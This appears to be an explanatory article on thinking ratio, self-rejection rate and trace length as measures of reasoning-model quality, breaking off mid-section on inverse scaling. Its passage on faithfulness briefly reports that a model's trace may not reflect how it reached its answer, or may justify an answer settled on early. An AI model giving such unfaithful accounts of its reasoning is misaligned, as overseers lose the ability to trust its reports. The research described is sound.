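# Thinking Ratio and Self-Rejection Rate as Measures of Reasoning Quality in AI Models

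## Reasoning traces and what counts as good reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and most leading models now work this way. Evaluators can measure the trace as well as the answer, and two of the simplest measures are proportions. The thinking ratio is the share of a model's output that is thinking. The self-rejection rate is how often the model discards a step, an approach or an answer it had put forward. Neither term has a settled definition, so a figure for either measure means little without the definition used.

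Thinking ratio and self-rejection rate are easy to compute but hard to interpret. A long trace in which the model often rejects its own earlier steps may result from careful reasoning, but it may also result from a hard question or a wordy model.

### What a reasoning model writes

The output comes in a fixed order: the trace, a marker that ends it, and the final answer. Take an invented example. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 4 or of 6, and the trace runs:

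> There are 25 multiples of 4 up to 100 and 16 multiples of 6, so the total is 41. Wait, 12 is a multiple of both, so I have counted it twice. The numbers counted twice are the multiples of 12, and there are 8 of them. That makes 41 − 8 = 33. Let me check with a smaller range. From 1 to 12 the same method gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and the list is 4, 6, 8, 12. Good, the answer is 33.

The end marker follows, and then the final answer, "There are 33 such numbers." In the trace, the model reconsiders and drops 41, and it checks its method on a range short enough to list. Stock phrases introduce both steps. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that "wait" and "alternatively" often signal reconsideration in the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

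The programmer Armin Ronacher pointed out in August 2026 that a trace is ordinary text. The model generates it the same way as the answer, and only special markers let software separate the two. In gpt-oss, a family of models OpenAI released for anyone to run, the markers label the trace "analysis" and the answer "final".

Models learn this format in training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained only by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). A template required the model to reason before answering, with the reasoning and the answer each inside their own tags. The model earned one reward for a right answer and another for keeping its thinking inside the tags. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning steps were correct, so a rambling trace that reached the right answer earned as much reward as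 a tidy one.

Outsiders often cannot read the trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a page of its developer documentation, explains that the company hides the text but reports the number of tokens in it and bills for them. In one sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that developers using Claude models receive either a summary written by a different model or nothing, and pay for the full thinking in both cases. An outsider can therefore measure how much an OpenAI model thinks, but not how often it rejects its own reasoning.

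### Tokens, characters and steps

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, using a vocabulary built from sample text. A common method repeatedly merges the pairs of symbols that occur together most often until the vocabulary is full. Developers use different samples and rules, so their tokenizers split the same text in different places. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in the model Fuyu and nine in the early Llama models.

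They also ran ten tokenizers over eight kinds of text and divided the number of characters by the number of tokens. The highest and lowest ratios differed by roughly 20 to 50 percent for most kinds of text, including prose and code, and by 100 percent for strings of digits and for emojis. A character is a single letter, digit, space or symbol (strictly, one Unicode code point). Some measures of traces count characters because a given text has the same number of them whichever model wrote it.

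It is less clear how much the choice of tokenizer matters in practice. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran one model's complete outputs through several mainstream tokenizers in *OckBench*, a benchmark of how many tokens models use, and the counts differed by at most 10 percent. But a tokenizer can also change between versions of a single model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the same input could produce up to about 1.35 times as many tokens as before. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the programmer Simon Willison measured a 1.46-fold increase on one long text, from 5,039 tokens to 7,335. An error of that size can hide a small difference between two models, though it cannot explain a tenfold one.

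Steps are a looser unit, because a step is one move in an argument and nothing in the text marks where it ends. Some researchers split traces at sentence or paragraph breaks, and others at words such as "wait". *THINK-Bench* (Li, Chang and Wu, 2025) uses a language model to split them. The invented trace above has seven steps if every sentence is a step, but three if a new step begins only at "Wait" and "Let me check". The model rejects one answer in the trace, so there is one rejection in seven steps by the first count and one in three by the second.

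### Four meanings of "reasoning quality"

Someone who says a model reasons well may mean that its final answer is correct, that its steps are sound, that it reaches the answer efficiently, or that the trace reflects how the model actually produced the answer. These qualities often occur together, but they don't have to.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace as valid when each step is correct under the rules of its field and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. An invalid trace can still reach a correct answer. Suppose one step in the invented trace were that the numbers counted twice are the multiples of 24, and the next were that there are 8 of them (there are 4). The answer would still be 33 because the two mistakes cancel.

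A model can also guess the right answer without reasoning that supports it. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, evaluates reasoning models on newly collected questions. The team had a language model label each available trace for several faults, including guessing an answer without solving the problem. On college course problems, no model's rate of guessing exceeded 12.5 percent. On word puzzles, the rates ranged from 21.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 75.9 percent for Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B solved 28.7 percent of the puzzles, but only about 24 percent of its traces were not labeled as guessing. If the labels are right, at least a few of its correct answers were guesses.

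Economy is how much a model writes to reach its answer. Du and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its maximum setting and GPT-5.4 at medium effort were almost equally accurate, at 82.5 and 82.0 percent, but the DeepSeek model used 26.3 times as many tokens. They had picked questions on which models' output lengths differ widely, so the gap on ordinary questions is probably smaller. They also found that Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 7,500 tokens, down from 28,600 for Opus 4.6, at nearly the same accuracy. Opus 4.7's tokenizer tends to produce more tokens from the same text, so the amount of text probably fell by more than those figures suggest.

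A trace can also continue after reaching the right answer. In tests by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 3,795 tokens, of which 1,883, about half, came after the first correct answer. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the scoring counts the whole trace as coming "after" when the model never found the right answer. Still, the model got 88.8 percent of the questions right, so most of the extra writing must come from questions it had already solved, and some of it was useful checking.

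Researchers usually call the remaining quality faithfulness. *ReFIne* (2025) defines a faithful trace as one that accurately reflects how the model arrives at its answer. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing this by altering a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the final answer changes. If it does not, the trace is weak evidence of how the model got there. Other researchers use the word differently. In the scoring guide of *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), "faithfulness" means that the reasoning is consistent and stays on topic, which is closer to soundness.

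A final answer that contradicts the trace is an easy sign of trouble to look for. The FlagEval team found such mismatches in 0 to 8.0 percent of responses to the course problems, depending on the model, and in 0 to 14.9 percent of responses to the word puzzles. The highest rate was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which the team had only summaries of the traces. Among models with full traces, the highest was 11.8 percent, for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. In one case, the summary of Gemini's reasoning ended on a wrong solution, but the response gave the right one, which was not in the summary and may have been in the full trace. The samples were small, about 80 puzzle responses per model, and the models date from 2025, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that mismatches occur. When they do, a score for the trace rates text that did not lead to the answer in the way it appears to. Agreement between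 the trace and the answer is weaker evidence of how the model reached the answer, because a model can settle on an answer early and write a trace that justifies it.

### Why evaluators use accuracy, and why they want something cheaper

Evaluators nearly always report final accuracy, because a program can check it. For mathematics and science questions, Du and colleagues extracted each final answer by rule and compared it with the answer key, and nobody had to read a trace. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey of methods for shortening traces, name accuracy and the number of tokens as the two primary metrics in that field. Research on traces draws on a small number of test sets:

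- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly competition for strong high-school students.
- HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, is another high-school competition, with many harder problems.
- MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics.
- HARP contains several thousand problems from US mathematics competitions, with difficulty labels.
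- GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

Accuracy on such sets has well-known weaknesses. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points of the score. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options each, so blind guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right. Nwadike and colleagues add that a model's training data may have included the test questions, or many very similar ones, so the model could produce the answers without working them out. They also object that accuracy doesn't help locate the error in a particular solution.

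Researchers commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's output, to grade anything beyond the answer. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, GPT-4o-mini scores each trace from 1 to 5 on four qualities. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the judge picks the better of two traces that both reached the correct answer, so the choice doesn't depend on correctness. One problem with LLM judges is that the judge may also be a model under test. Li and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also used it to write the reference steps for their questions and to match other models' steps against them. Nwadike and colleagues treat a judge's scores as weaker evidence than a mechanical check, such as redoing the arithmetic in each step.

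Judges are also slow and expensive on long texts, and a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Answer keys exist only for test questions, so they can't help someone who asks a model a new question, or a developer who has to choose among several sampled answers to one. Counting tokens or searching for the word "wait" costs almost nothing and needs no key, so simple proportions of the trace are tempting stand-ins for quality.

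Before relying on such a number, researchers usually test whether it predicts which responses are correct on questions with known answers. That test covers only one of the four meanings. A measure can predict correctness without showing whether the steps were sound or the trace was faithful.

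## Thinking ratio: the share of the output spent thinking

The simplest thinking ratio is the number of tokens in the trace divided by the number of tokens in the whole output. If T is the number of thinking tokens and A the number of answer tokens, then

R = T / (T + A).

For the OpenAI sample response described earlier, R is 1,024 / 1,186, or 0.863. R is 0 when a model answers without a trace and 1 when it writes a trace but never answers. The calculation does not include the length of the question.

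### How the ratio behaves

Four invented responses show what happens to R as T and A change:

| Thinking tokens (T) | Answer tokens (A) | T divided by A | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.990 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 0.833 |

Ten times as much thinking raises R only from 0.909 to 0.990, because R cannot exceed 1 and was already close to it. The response with 4,000 thinking tokens has four times as much thinking as the first but the same R, because its answer is also four times as long.

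R depends only on T divided by A, so doubling the trace has the same effect as halving the answer. Because the answer is usually shorter than the trace, adding a token to the answer usually changes R far more than adding one to the trace. Adding 100 tokens to the first trace would raise R from 0.909 to 0.917, while adding 100 tokens to the first answer would lower it to 0.833. A model that explains its result in two paragraphs will therefore have a lower R than a model that states only the number, even if their traces are identical.

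Reasoning models often spend nearly all of their output on thinking. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) reports a measure similar to R called the reasoning cost share, which is the cost of the thinking tokens divided by the total cost of the run, including the input. Across the paper's runs of reasoning models on seven benchmarks, the median share was 94.7 percent, and several runs exceeded 99 percent. R for the same runs must be at least as high, because the paper prices thinking and answer tokens at the same rate and including the input can only lower the share. The low shares came mainly from runs at low reasoning effort and from tasks with long answers.

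One of their comparisons shows that a higher share may improve accuracy very little. When GPT-5.5 moved from its "high" to its "xhigh" effort setting on GPQA-Diamond, its reasoning cost share rose from 76.7 to 85.5 percent, and their efficiency figures imply that it wrote about 70 percent more tokens. Accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points, which is less than one question on a 198-question test.

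A model's average thinking ratio also depends on how the evaluator calculates it. Suppose a model writes 100 thinking tokens for an easy question and 10,000 for a hard one, with a 100-token answer each time. The two ratios are 0.500 and 0.990, and their mean is 0.745. Dividing total thinking tokens by total output tokens instead gives 0.981, because the hard question accounts for most of the tokens. Wani and colleagues used mean token counts for each benchmark, which gives the same result as dividing the totals.

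R is hard to interpret for LLM judges because their answers are so short. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes judges that read a question and two responses, write a trace, and then name the better response. On RewardBench, a test for such judges, every answer from the largest one took fewer than 100 tokens. With a 1,000-token trace, R is 0.910 if the answer is 99 tokens long and 0.990 if it is 10. Making the trace ten times longer would raise R by the same amount, but this difference could come from leaving out one sentence of explanation. If all the answers were the same length, R would rank the judges' outputs exactly as trace length does and add no information. In the same work, raising the limit on thinking made the judges more accurate while their answers stayed under a 100-token cap. R presumably rose with accuracy in that experiment, but only because the traces got longer.

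A run that reaches its token limit while still thinking produces no answer tokens, so its R is 1, the highest possible value, and there is no answer to mark. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that thinking runs on AIME gave an answer slightly less often than non-thinking runs because more of them ran out of tokens. Including these unfinished runs in the average raises R more for models that fail to finish more often.

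### Measures with similar names

*Ada-R1* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2025) uses "Thinking Ratio" differently, to mean the share of responses that contain words typical of long reasoning, such as "wait" or "recheck". A whole response counts as thinking if it contains even one of these words, and as non-thinking otherwise, even if its trace is long.

Ada-R1 was designed to reason at length only when a problem requires it. The paper that introduced it compared it with three other models on part of the MATH test set. The original reasoning model gave thinking responses 98 percent of the time, and Ada-R1 did so 28 percent of the time. A model trained to prefer its shortest responses to its longest gave them 66 percent of the time. A merged model, made by averaging the original model's parameters with those of a version trained to answer briefly, gave them 6 percent of the time.

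The merged model got 68 percent of its thinking responses right and 81 percent of its non-thinking ones. Ada-R1 got 96 percent of its non-thinking responses right. The gap between the merged model's two scores doesn't show that thinking lowers accuracy, because its thinking responses may have been mostly attempts at harder problems, where more errors are expected. Luo and colleagues found that Ada-R1's share of thinking responses rose with problem difficulty across the five levels that MATH assigns, and the merged model may have behaved similarly.

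The chain-of-thought trigger rate is also a share of responses. Zhu and Li define it as the fraction of users' queries for which a model starts a long trace. They credit it to a 2025 paper by Lou and colleagues, who used it to show how far they had reduced unnecessary reasoning. It is useful for models that can either think or answer directly. For a model that always thinks, the rate is 100 percent whether its traces run to 50 tokens or 50,000. *When2Think* (2026) reports the opposite, a "selection ratio" for the non-thinking mode.

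The phrase "thinking tokens" can also mislead. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) uses it for single words such as "wait" and "but", and counts an average of 106 of them per response. A ratio based on that count would measure how often a model uses certain words, and could be tiny even when the response is almost all trace. The deep-thinking ratio in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) is the share of tokens for which the model's prediction settles only in its late layers.

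No paper appears to define "thinking ratio" and "self-rejection rate" together as a pair of measures, which is one reason the terms remain unsettled.

### Where the trace ends

R treats everything before the end marker as thinking and everything after it as answer, which is reasonable for ordinary responses. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 label every sentence in responses from 15 models by its function, such as exploring an idea or verifying a result. Reasoning models often alternated between exploring and checking in their traces, but did so much less in their final answers, which were mostly linear.

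The assumption can fail when software cuts a trace short. Some methods save tokens by detecting signs that the model has settled on an answer and then inserting the end marker. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these methods on four models and five benchmarks. Sometimes a model kept reasoning where the answer should have been, wrote a second end marker, and only then answered.

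How often this happened depended heavily on the model. It affected fewer than 3 percent of responses from R1-Distill-1.5B and Qwen3-14B, on average across the benchmarks. The averages under the two methods were 16 and 28 percent for R1-Distill-14B, and 34 and 23 percent for QwQ-32B. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-14B produced no second markers when it had ended the trace by itself, but the rate was about 40 percent when the forced stop removed more than 90 percent of the trace.

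The leaked text can be much longer than the real answer. With one of the methods, R1-Distill-14B wrote a second marker in eight of its 30 AIME responses. In those eight, the median length was 4,674 tokens between the inserted marker and the last one, and 463 tokens after the last one. "Wait" appeared a median of 22 times in the first stretch and not at all in the second. For a response with those lengths and 2,000 thinking tokens before the forced stop, R is 0.28 if the trace ends at the inserted marker and 0.94 if it ends at the last one.

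The last marker is the better place to separate thinking from answer, because the leaked text seems to be reasoning that the model would otherwise have done in the trace. Across 168 such responses, the leaked text tended to be longer when the forced stop had saved more thinking (a correlation of 0.67). Koh and colleagues also suppressed most of the leakage by making the model attend more strongly to the inserted marker. Accuracy then fell from 91.9 to 79.8 percent on the affected MATH-500 responses but did not change on the few affected AIME responses. Given the MATH-500 drop, at least some of the leaked text was probably helping the model reach the right answer.

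Other models reason in the answer without any marker. Developers market "instruct" models as answering directly, but *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens* (Marie, 2026) reports that several recent ones write thousands of tokens of hesitation, self-questioning and partial attempts on AIME problems. One of them, Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the earlier Qwen3 with thinking turned off. These models have no separate trace, so both R and the trigger rate are 0, although much of the output is reasoning. The word search in *Ada-R1* would probably catch many of these responses.

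A model can therefore have an R of 0 and still reason a lot or write a lot. Wani and colleagues found that a non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 produced 870,000 output tokens on an instruction-following test, compared with 48,000 for the reasoning version. They suspected a malfunction, such as endless repetition, and left the pair out of their averages. This problem is visible in the token count but not in R.

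### When the provider hides the trace

An outsider can calculate R from two numbers, without reading the trace. *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (Laurent, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all charge the same rate for thinking tokens as for visible output, so an outsider can work out T + A from the bill. OpenAI also reports T separately. For some closed models, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis publishes average thinking and answer token counts for each benchmark, and Wani and colleagues took most of their data from these figures.

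The visible text is a poor substitute for these counts. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared the number of tokens billed with the number of characters shown in the trace and answer combined, for models available in mid-2025. A token is usually about three characters, so far fewer characters per billed token means that some of the text was not shown.

| Models | Visible characters per billed token | Likely explanation |
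|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | about 3 to 3.4 | The whole trace is visible |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8 | Most of the trace is visible |
| Gemini models | about 1 | The visible text is a condensed version of the trace |
| OpenAI models and other Claude models | 0.3 | Only a summary is visible |

The visible text from Gemini models still grew in proportion to the tokens billed, so a user could tell which of two traces was longer. For the OpenAI models and the other Claude models, the visible text did not grow with the trace, so a user could not judge a trace's length by looking at it.

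Nous Research also found that the thinking counts reported by the software were sometimes wrong. For Claude models the count covered only the summary, and for some other models it exceeded the length of the entire output, which is impossible. When a count failed their checks and the trace was not available, they estimated T by subtraction:

T ≈ billed output tokens − (characters in the answer / 3.1).

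Suppose a provider bills 2,000 output tokens and the answer has 620 characters. At 3.1 characters per token, the answer is about 200 tokens, so T is about 1,800 and R is about 0.90. The constant 3.1 is an average that can become outdated when a developer changes its tokenizer. After a 1.35-fold increase in tokens, like the one Anthropic warned of for Claude Opus 4.7, the same answer would take about 270 tokens and R would be about 0.87. That error is acceptable in a rough estimate, but it is larger than the difference between two models with ratios of 0.88 and 0.90.

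For visible traces, they used a second formula, which divides the billed tokens between trace and answer according to the number of characters in each. It works only if the text is complete. If the user in the example above saw a 600-character summary of the trace, the formula would give an R of 0.49 instead of 0.90. Subtraction is much safer when the trace is summarized.

### Whether the ratio predicts correct answers

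Hardly anyone has tested the plain token share against accuracy while also taking length into account. The closest attempt is the study that labeled sentences by function, in which Li, Fan and colleagues analyzed 500 traces from five open reasoning models working on competition mathematics. They predicted which answers were correct using Lasso logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and pushes the weights of less useful features to zero. The 75 features were the total number of tokens, the number of thinking tokens, the thinking-token ratio (apparently R), the share of text with each of eight functions, and the frequency of each move from one function to another.

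The thinking ratio had a weight of +0.22 and the total number of tokens a weight of −0.36. With the other features held constant, a higher ratio was associated with correct answers and a longer output with wrong ones. Several features had weights larger in magnitude than either, including the share of text spent exploring (−0.54) and moving from exploring to monitoring progress (+0.41).

The positive weight is weak evidence that a larger share of thinking helps. When the total length is fixed, R can be higher only if the answer is shorter. In a 10,000-token output, for example, raising R from 0.95 to 0.97 lengthens the trace by about 2 percent, from 9,500 to 9,700 tokens, but shortens the answer by 40 percent, from 500 to 300. So the result may mean only that correct responses tended to have shorter answers, perhaps because a model that is unsure of its result explains more. The features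 also left out the difficulty of the question and which model wrote the trace, and either could affect both R and accuracy. Finally, the three length features overlap so much that how the method divides weight among them is somewhat arbitrary.

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) analyzed a larger set of 9,132 mathematics responses, half of them correct, and classified the thinking in each trace into six types. The mix of types and the moves between them predicted correctness better than the number of tokens alone. The features did not include R, so the result concerns the content of a trace, not its share of the output.

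No published study appears to have compared R across several responses to the same question while holding length fixed. Even a careful test would reveal little that is specific to R, because R is calculated only from T and A. When answers are equally long, ranking responses by R is the same as ranking them by trace length. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that shorter traces for the same question tend to be more accurate, so among responses to one question with equally long answers, the one with the highest R is probably somewhat less likely to be right.

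## Testing a measure against accuracy: the case of trace length

Studies of trace length are the best available guide to what the thinking ratio can predict, but their results seem to conflict. Long traces tend to end in wrong answers, yet models usually do better on hard problems when they are allowed to think longer. Much of this conflict comes from differences in how researchers test length.

There are four common ways to test a trace measure against accuracy. From the weakest evidence to the strongest, they are:

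1. Pool the traces for many different questions and check whether the measure correlates with correctness.
2. Compare only traces for the same question.
3. Sample several responses to each question, keep the one the measure favors, and check whether accuracy is higher than with a random pick.
4. Change the trace, or the budget for thinking, and check whether accuracy changes.

Showing that length itself affects the answer requires changing the trace or the budget. A measure can still help a user pick good answers without such evidence, because a feature of the trace can indicate a wrong answer without causing it.

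### Pooled traces and question difficulty

Suppose a model solves an easy question 90 percent of the time and a hard one 30 percent of the time, however long its trace is. It usually writes less on the easy question, so among 100 short traces, 80 are for the easy question and 20 for the hard one. Among 100 long traces, the numbers are reversed.

| | Easy question | Hard question | Both together |
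|---|---|---|---|
| Short traces | 72 of 80 correct | 6 of 20 correct | 78 of 100 correct |
| Long traces | 18 of 20 correct | 24 of 80 correct | 42 of 100 correct |

On each question, short and long traces are equally accurate. When the questions are pooled, though, short traces are correct 78 percent of the time and long traces 42 percent, and the correlation between being long and being correct is −0.37. This correlation arises only because the hard question produces both more long traces and more wrong answers, which makes question difficulty a confounder.

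Real pooled data often look like this. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted responses to MATH-500 into ten equal groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3 percent right in its third and fourth shortest groups, where it did best, but only 44.4 percent in its longest. The paper takes an unusually long trace from this model as a sign that it is struggling, but the longest group presumably also contains many of the hardest problems, and the pooled figures can't separate the two explanations. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4 percent right in its longest group, perhaps because it can solve most of the hard problems too.

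A confounded measure can still be useful for prediction. Trace length can help someone choose which answers to double-check, even if it works by revealing which questions are hard. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested length for this purpose using AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. On MATH-500, it worked as well for ordinary models (0.878 on average) as for reasoning models (0.872), so the signal does not depend on training a model to reason. Length transferred poorly, with its score falling by 0.079 to 0.220 outside the original domain, more than for any other signal in the paper.

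A measure that predicts accuracy well on average can still misjudge many individual responses. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on measuring models' uncertainty, found that the lengths of correct and incorrect responses overlap substantially, and concluded that length is not enough to judge a single response.

### Why averages over bins look so strong

Researchers often sort traces into five bins by a measure, average the accuracy in each bin, and correlate the five averages with the measure. This correlation is usually much larger than the correlation across individual traces.

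Suppose traces are sorted by length into five equal bins, with accuracies of 70, 65, 60, 55 and 50 percent from shortest to longest. These accuracies lie on a straight line, so their correlation with bin number is −1.0, the strongest possible. Across individual traces, the correlation between bin number and correctness is only −0.14, so bin number explains about 2 percent of the variation in correctness. A randomly chosen correct trace falls in a bin of shorter traces than a randomly chosen wrong one about 58 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

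The gap arises because a single answer is either right or wrong, and most of that variation occurs inside each bin. Averaging removes it and leaves only the trend between bins. Adding more traces would make the averages less noisy and bring the coefficient closer to 1 or −1 for any steady trend, however slight. A coefficient from bins therefore shows how closely the averages follow a line, but not how steep the line is or how often the measure would give the wrong result for a single trace.

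With few traces per bin, five points can line up by chance. If the data are random, normally distributed noise, the correlation coefficient across five points is above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 39 percent of the time. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* uses five bins for all its coefficients, including an average of −0.594 for token count, so they are not comparable with correlations across single traces.

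### Comparing traces for the same question

To remove the effect of difficulty, an evaluator can sample several traces per question and subtract each question's own averages. Let x be a trace's length and let y be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If x̄ and ȳ are the averages for that question, the within-question correlation is

r = correlation between (x − x̄) and (y − ȳ), across all traces.

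In the invented example, short and long traces are both as accurate as the average for their question, so this correlation is 0 and the apparent advantage of short traces disappears.

The result depends on questions the model solves some of the time. If the model always or never solves a question, y − ȳ is 0 for every trace, so the question provides no information about what separates right from wrong answers. Lengths also vary more in absolute terms on questions with long traces, so those questions can dominate the result. To avoid this, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranks the traces for each question from shortest to longest, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* rescales their lengths so that the shortest is 0 and the longest is 1.

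With that scaling, *Thoughtology* found that accuracy on AIME 2024 problems rose with length to a peak and then fell for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar peak in three Qwen3 models, but only on questions the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. Accuracy on those questions was highest when a trace was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter. Length made little difference on easier and harder questions.

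Part of the peak that He and colleagues found may come from their method. They measured each trace's distance from the average length of the correct traces for that question, in units of those traces' standard deviation. Correct traces therefore cluster around zero, while wrong ones can fall anywhere. If a question has only two correct traces, both will lie within one standard deviation of zero even if length is unrelated to accuracy. The artifact would be hard to notice on very easy or very hard questions, where accuracy is close to 100% or 0%.

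Other comparisons find a smaller or different effect. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) took at least 30 responses to each GPQA question and split them at that question's median length. Average accuracy was similar in the two halves, but wrong answers in the longer half were less likely to repeat the same mistake across samples.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same question by people and by six reasoning models. On visual puzzles and on questions that test intuition, the models' failed traces were longer than their successful ones. On a test of relational reasoning, whether the models' failed traces were longer or shorter depended on the statistical method, and each model made only five to eight errors. Wang had one attempt per model at each question, so the study compares attempts by different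 models and doesn't show whether the same model does worse when it happens to write more.

Pooling can also hide a relationship, as it did in the human data. On the same visual puzzle, people who succeeded spent roughly 27 percent longer than people who failed, perhaps because some who failed gave up early. But people also solved easier puzzles faster and more often. When the puzzles were pooled, these two patterns nearly canceled out, so successful and failed attempts took about the same time.

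### Choosing the shortest of several answers

If shorter traces for the same question are more often right, a user should get more correct answers by sampling several and keeping the shortest. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) tried this with 20 responses per question in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each.

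| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

The shortest trace was more accurate than a random one for every model, but for three of the four the gain was only 2 to 5 points. The longest trace was 12 to 19 points less accurate than a random one. On GPQA-Diamond, the shortest trace gained at most 4 points and did slightly worse than random for R1-670B, while the longest again did clearly worse. An exceptionally long trace is therefore much stronger evidence of a wrong answer than an exceptionally short one is of a right answer. That would also explain why Hägele and colleagues saw so little difference between halves, since splitting at the median mixes the extreme traces with ordinary ones. Hassid and colleagues excluded traces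 that ran out of tokens, so unfinished answers don't account for the losses.

A random pick is also a weak baseline. With several samples, most people would take the most common answer. Hassid and colleagues found that the shortest trace beat this majority vote when there were few samples, but with more samples the vote did better for three of the four models. A vote among only the three shortest traces beat the full vote for nearly all models and sample sizes. Length seems to add some information to the vote, but is a poor replacement for it.

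These results agree with *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, but Hassid and colleagues found that harder questions still took longer traces to solve. The results therefore don't imply that hard questions need little thinking.

### Programming tasks where more steps went with success

The clearest evidence in favor of length comes from a small set of programming tasks. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, gave 100 tasks to six reasoning models and asked them to write their reasoning in numbered steps. On the 14 hard tasks, step count correlated positively with success for Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking (rank correlation 0.79) and o3-mini (a much weaker 0.22), and negatively for DeepSeek-R1 (−0.58) and QwQ (−0.52). Across the broader set of tasks, the correlations were close to zero for every model.

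The Gemini model solved four of the 14 hard tasks. Its coefficient of 0.79 is about the highest possible with four successes, so the solved tasks must have been the ones with the most steps, or very nearly. DeepSeek-R1 solved only two, so its coefficient depends entirely on where those two fall in the ranking. Each coefficient also compares different tasks, so difficulty could affect it. But models normally take more steps on difficult tasks and fail them more often, which makes the Gemini result harder to dismiss.

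But a trace with many more steps may be only slightly longer. The Gemini model's successful attempts averaged 13.75 steps of about 44 words, and its failures 8.1 steps of about 67 words. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 610 words for a success and 540 for a failure, a much smaller gap than the one in step counts. QwQ used fewer but wordier steps when it succeeded on hard tasks, and the same calculation gives about 190 words for a success and 180 for a failure. Its negative correlation between step count and success therefore comes almost entirely from how it divided the text into steps rather than how much it wrote.

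Xue and colleagues also reran failed tasks and asked for 10 to 100 percent more steps. This solved some tasks at certain settings, but results did not improve steadily as the number of steps rose. In one case, going from six steps to nine led the model to handle missing and empty files, and its program then passed. When they reran solved tasks with fewer steps, the models still solved many of the easier ones after cuts of 10 to 30 percent, but most models failed the hard ones after a cut of only 10 percent.

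Both results may be partly due to chance. A model can give a different answer each time it runs, so on a second attempt at any length, some failed tasks would pass and some solved tasks would fail. Testing added steps only on failed tasks can therefore make them look helpful, and testing cuts only on solved tasks can make them look harmful.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason longer, a pattern they call inverse scaling. They tested nine models in two ways. In the "natural" setup, they took five responses to each question without mentioning length, ranked each question's responses from shortest to longest, and averaged the accuracy at each rank across questions. In the "controlled" setup, they asked for a certain amount of thinking, using a token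 target or an effort setting.

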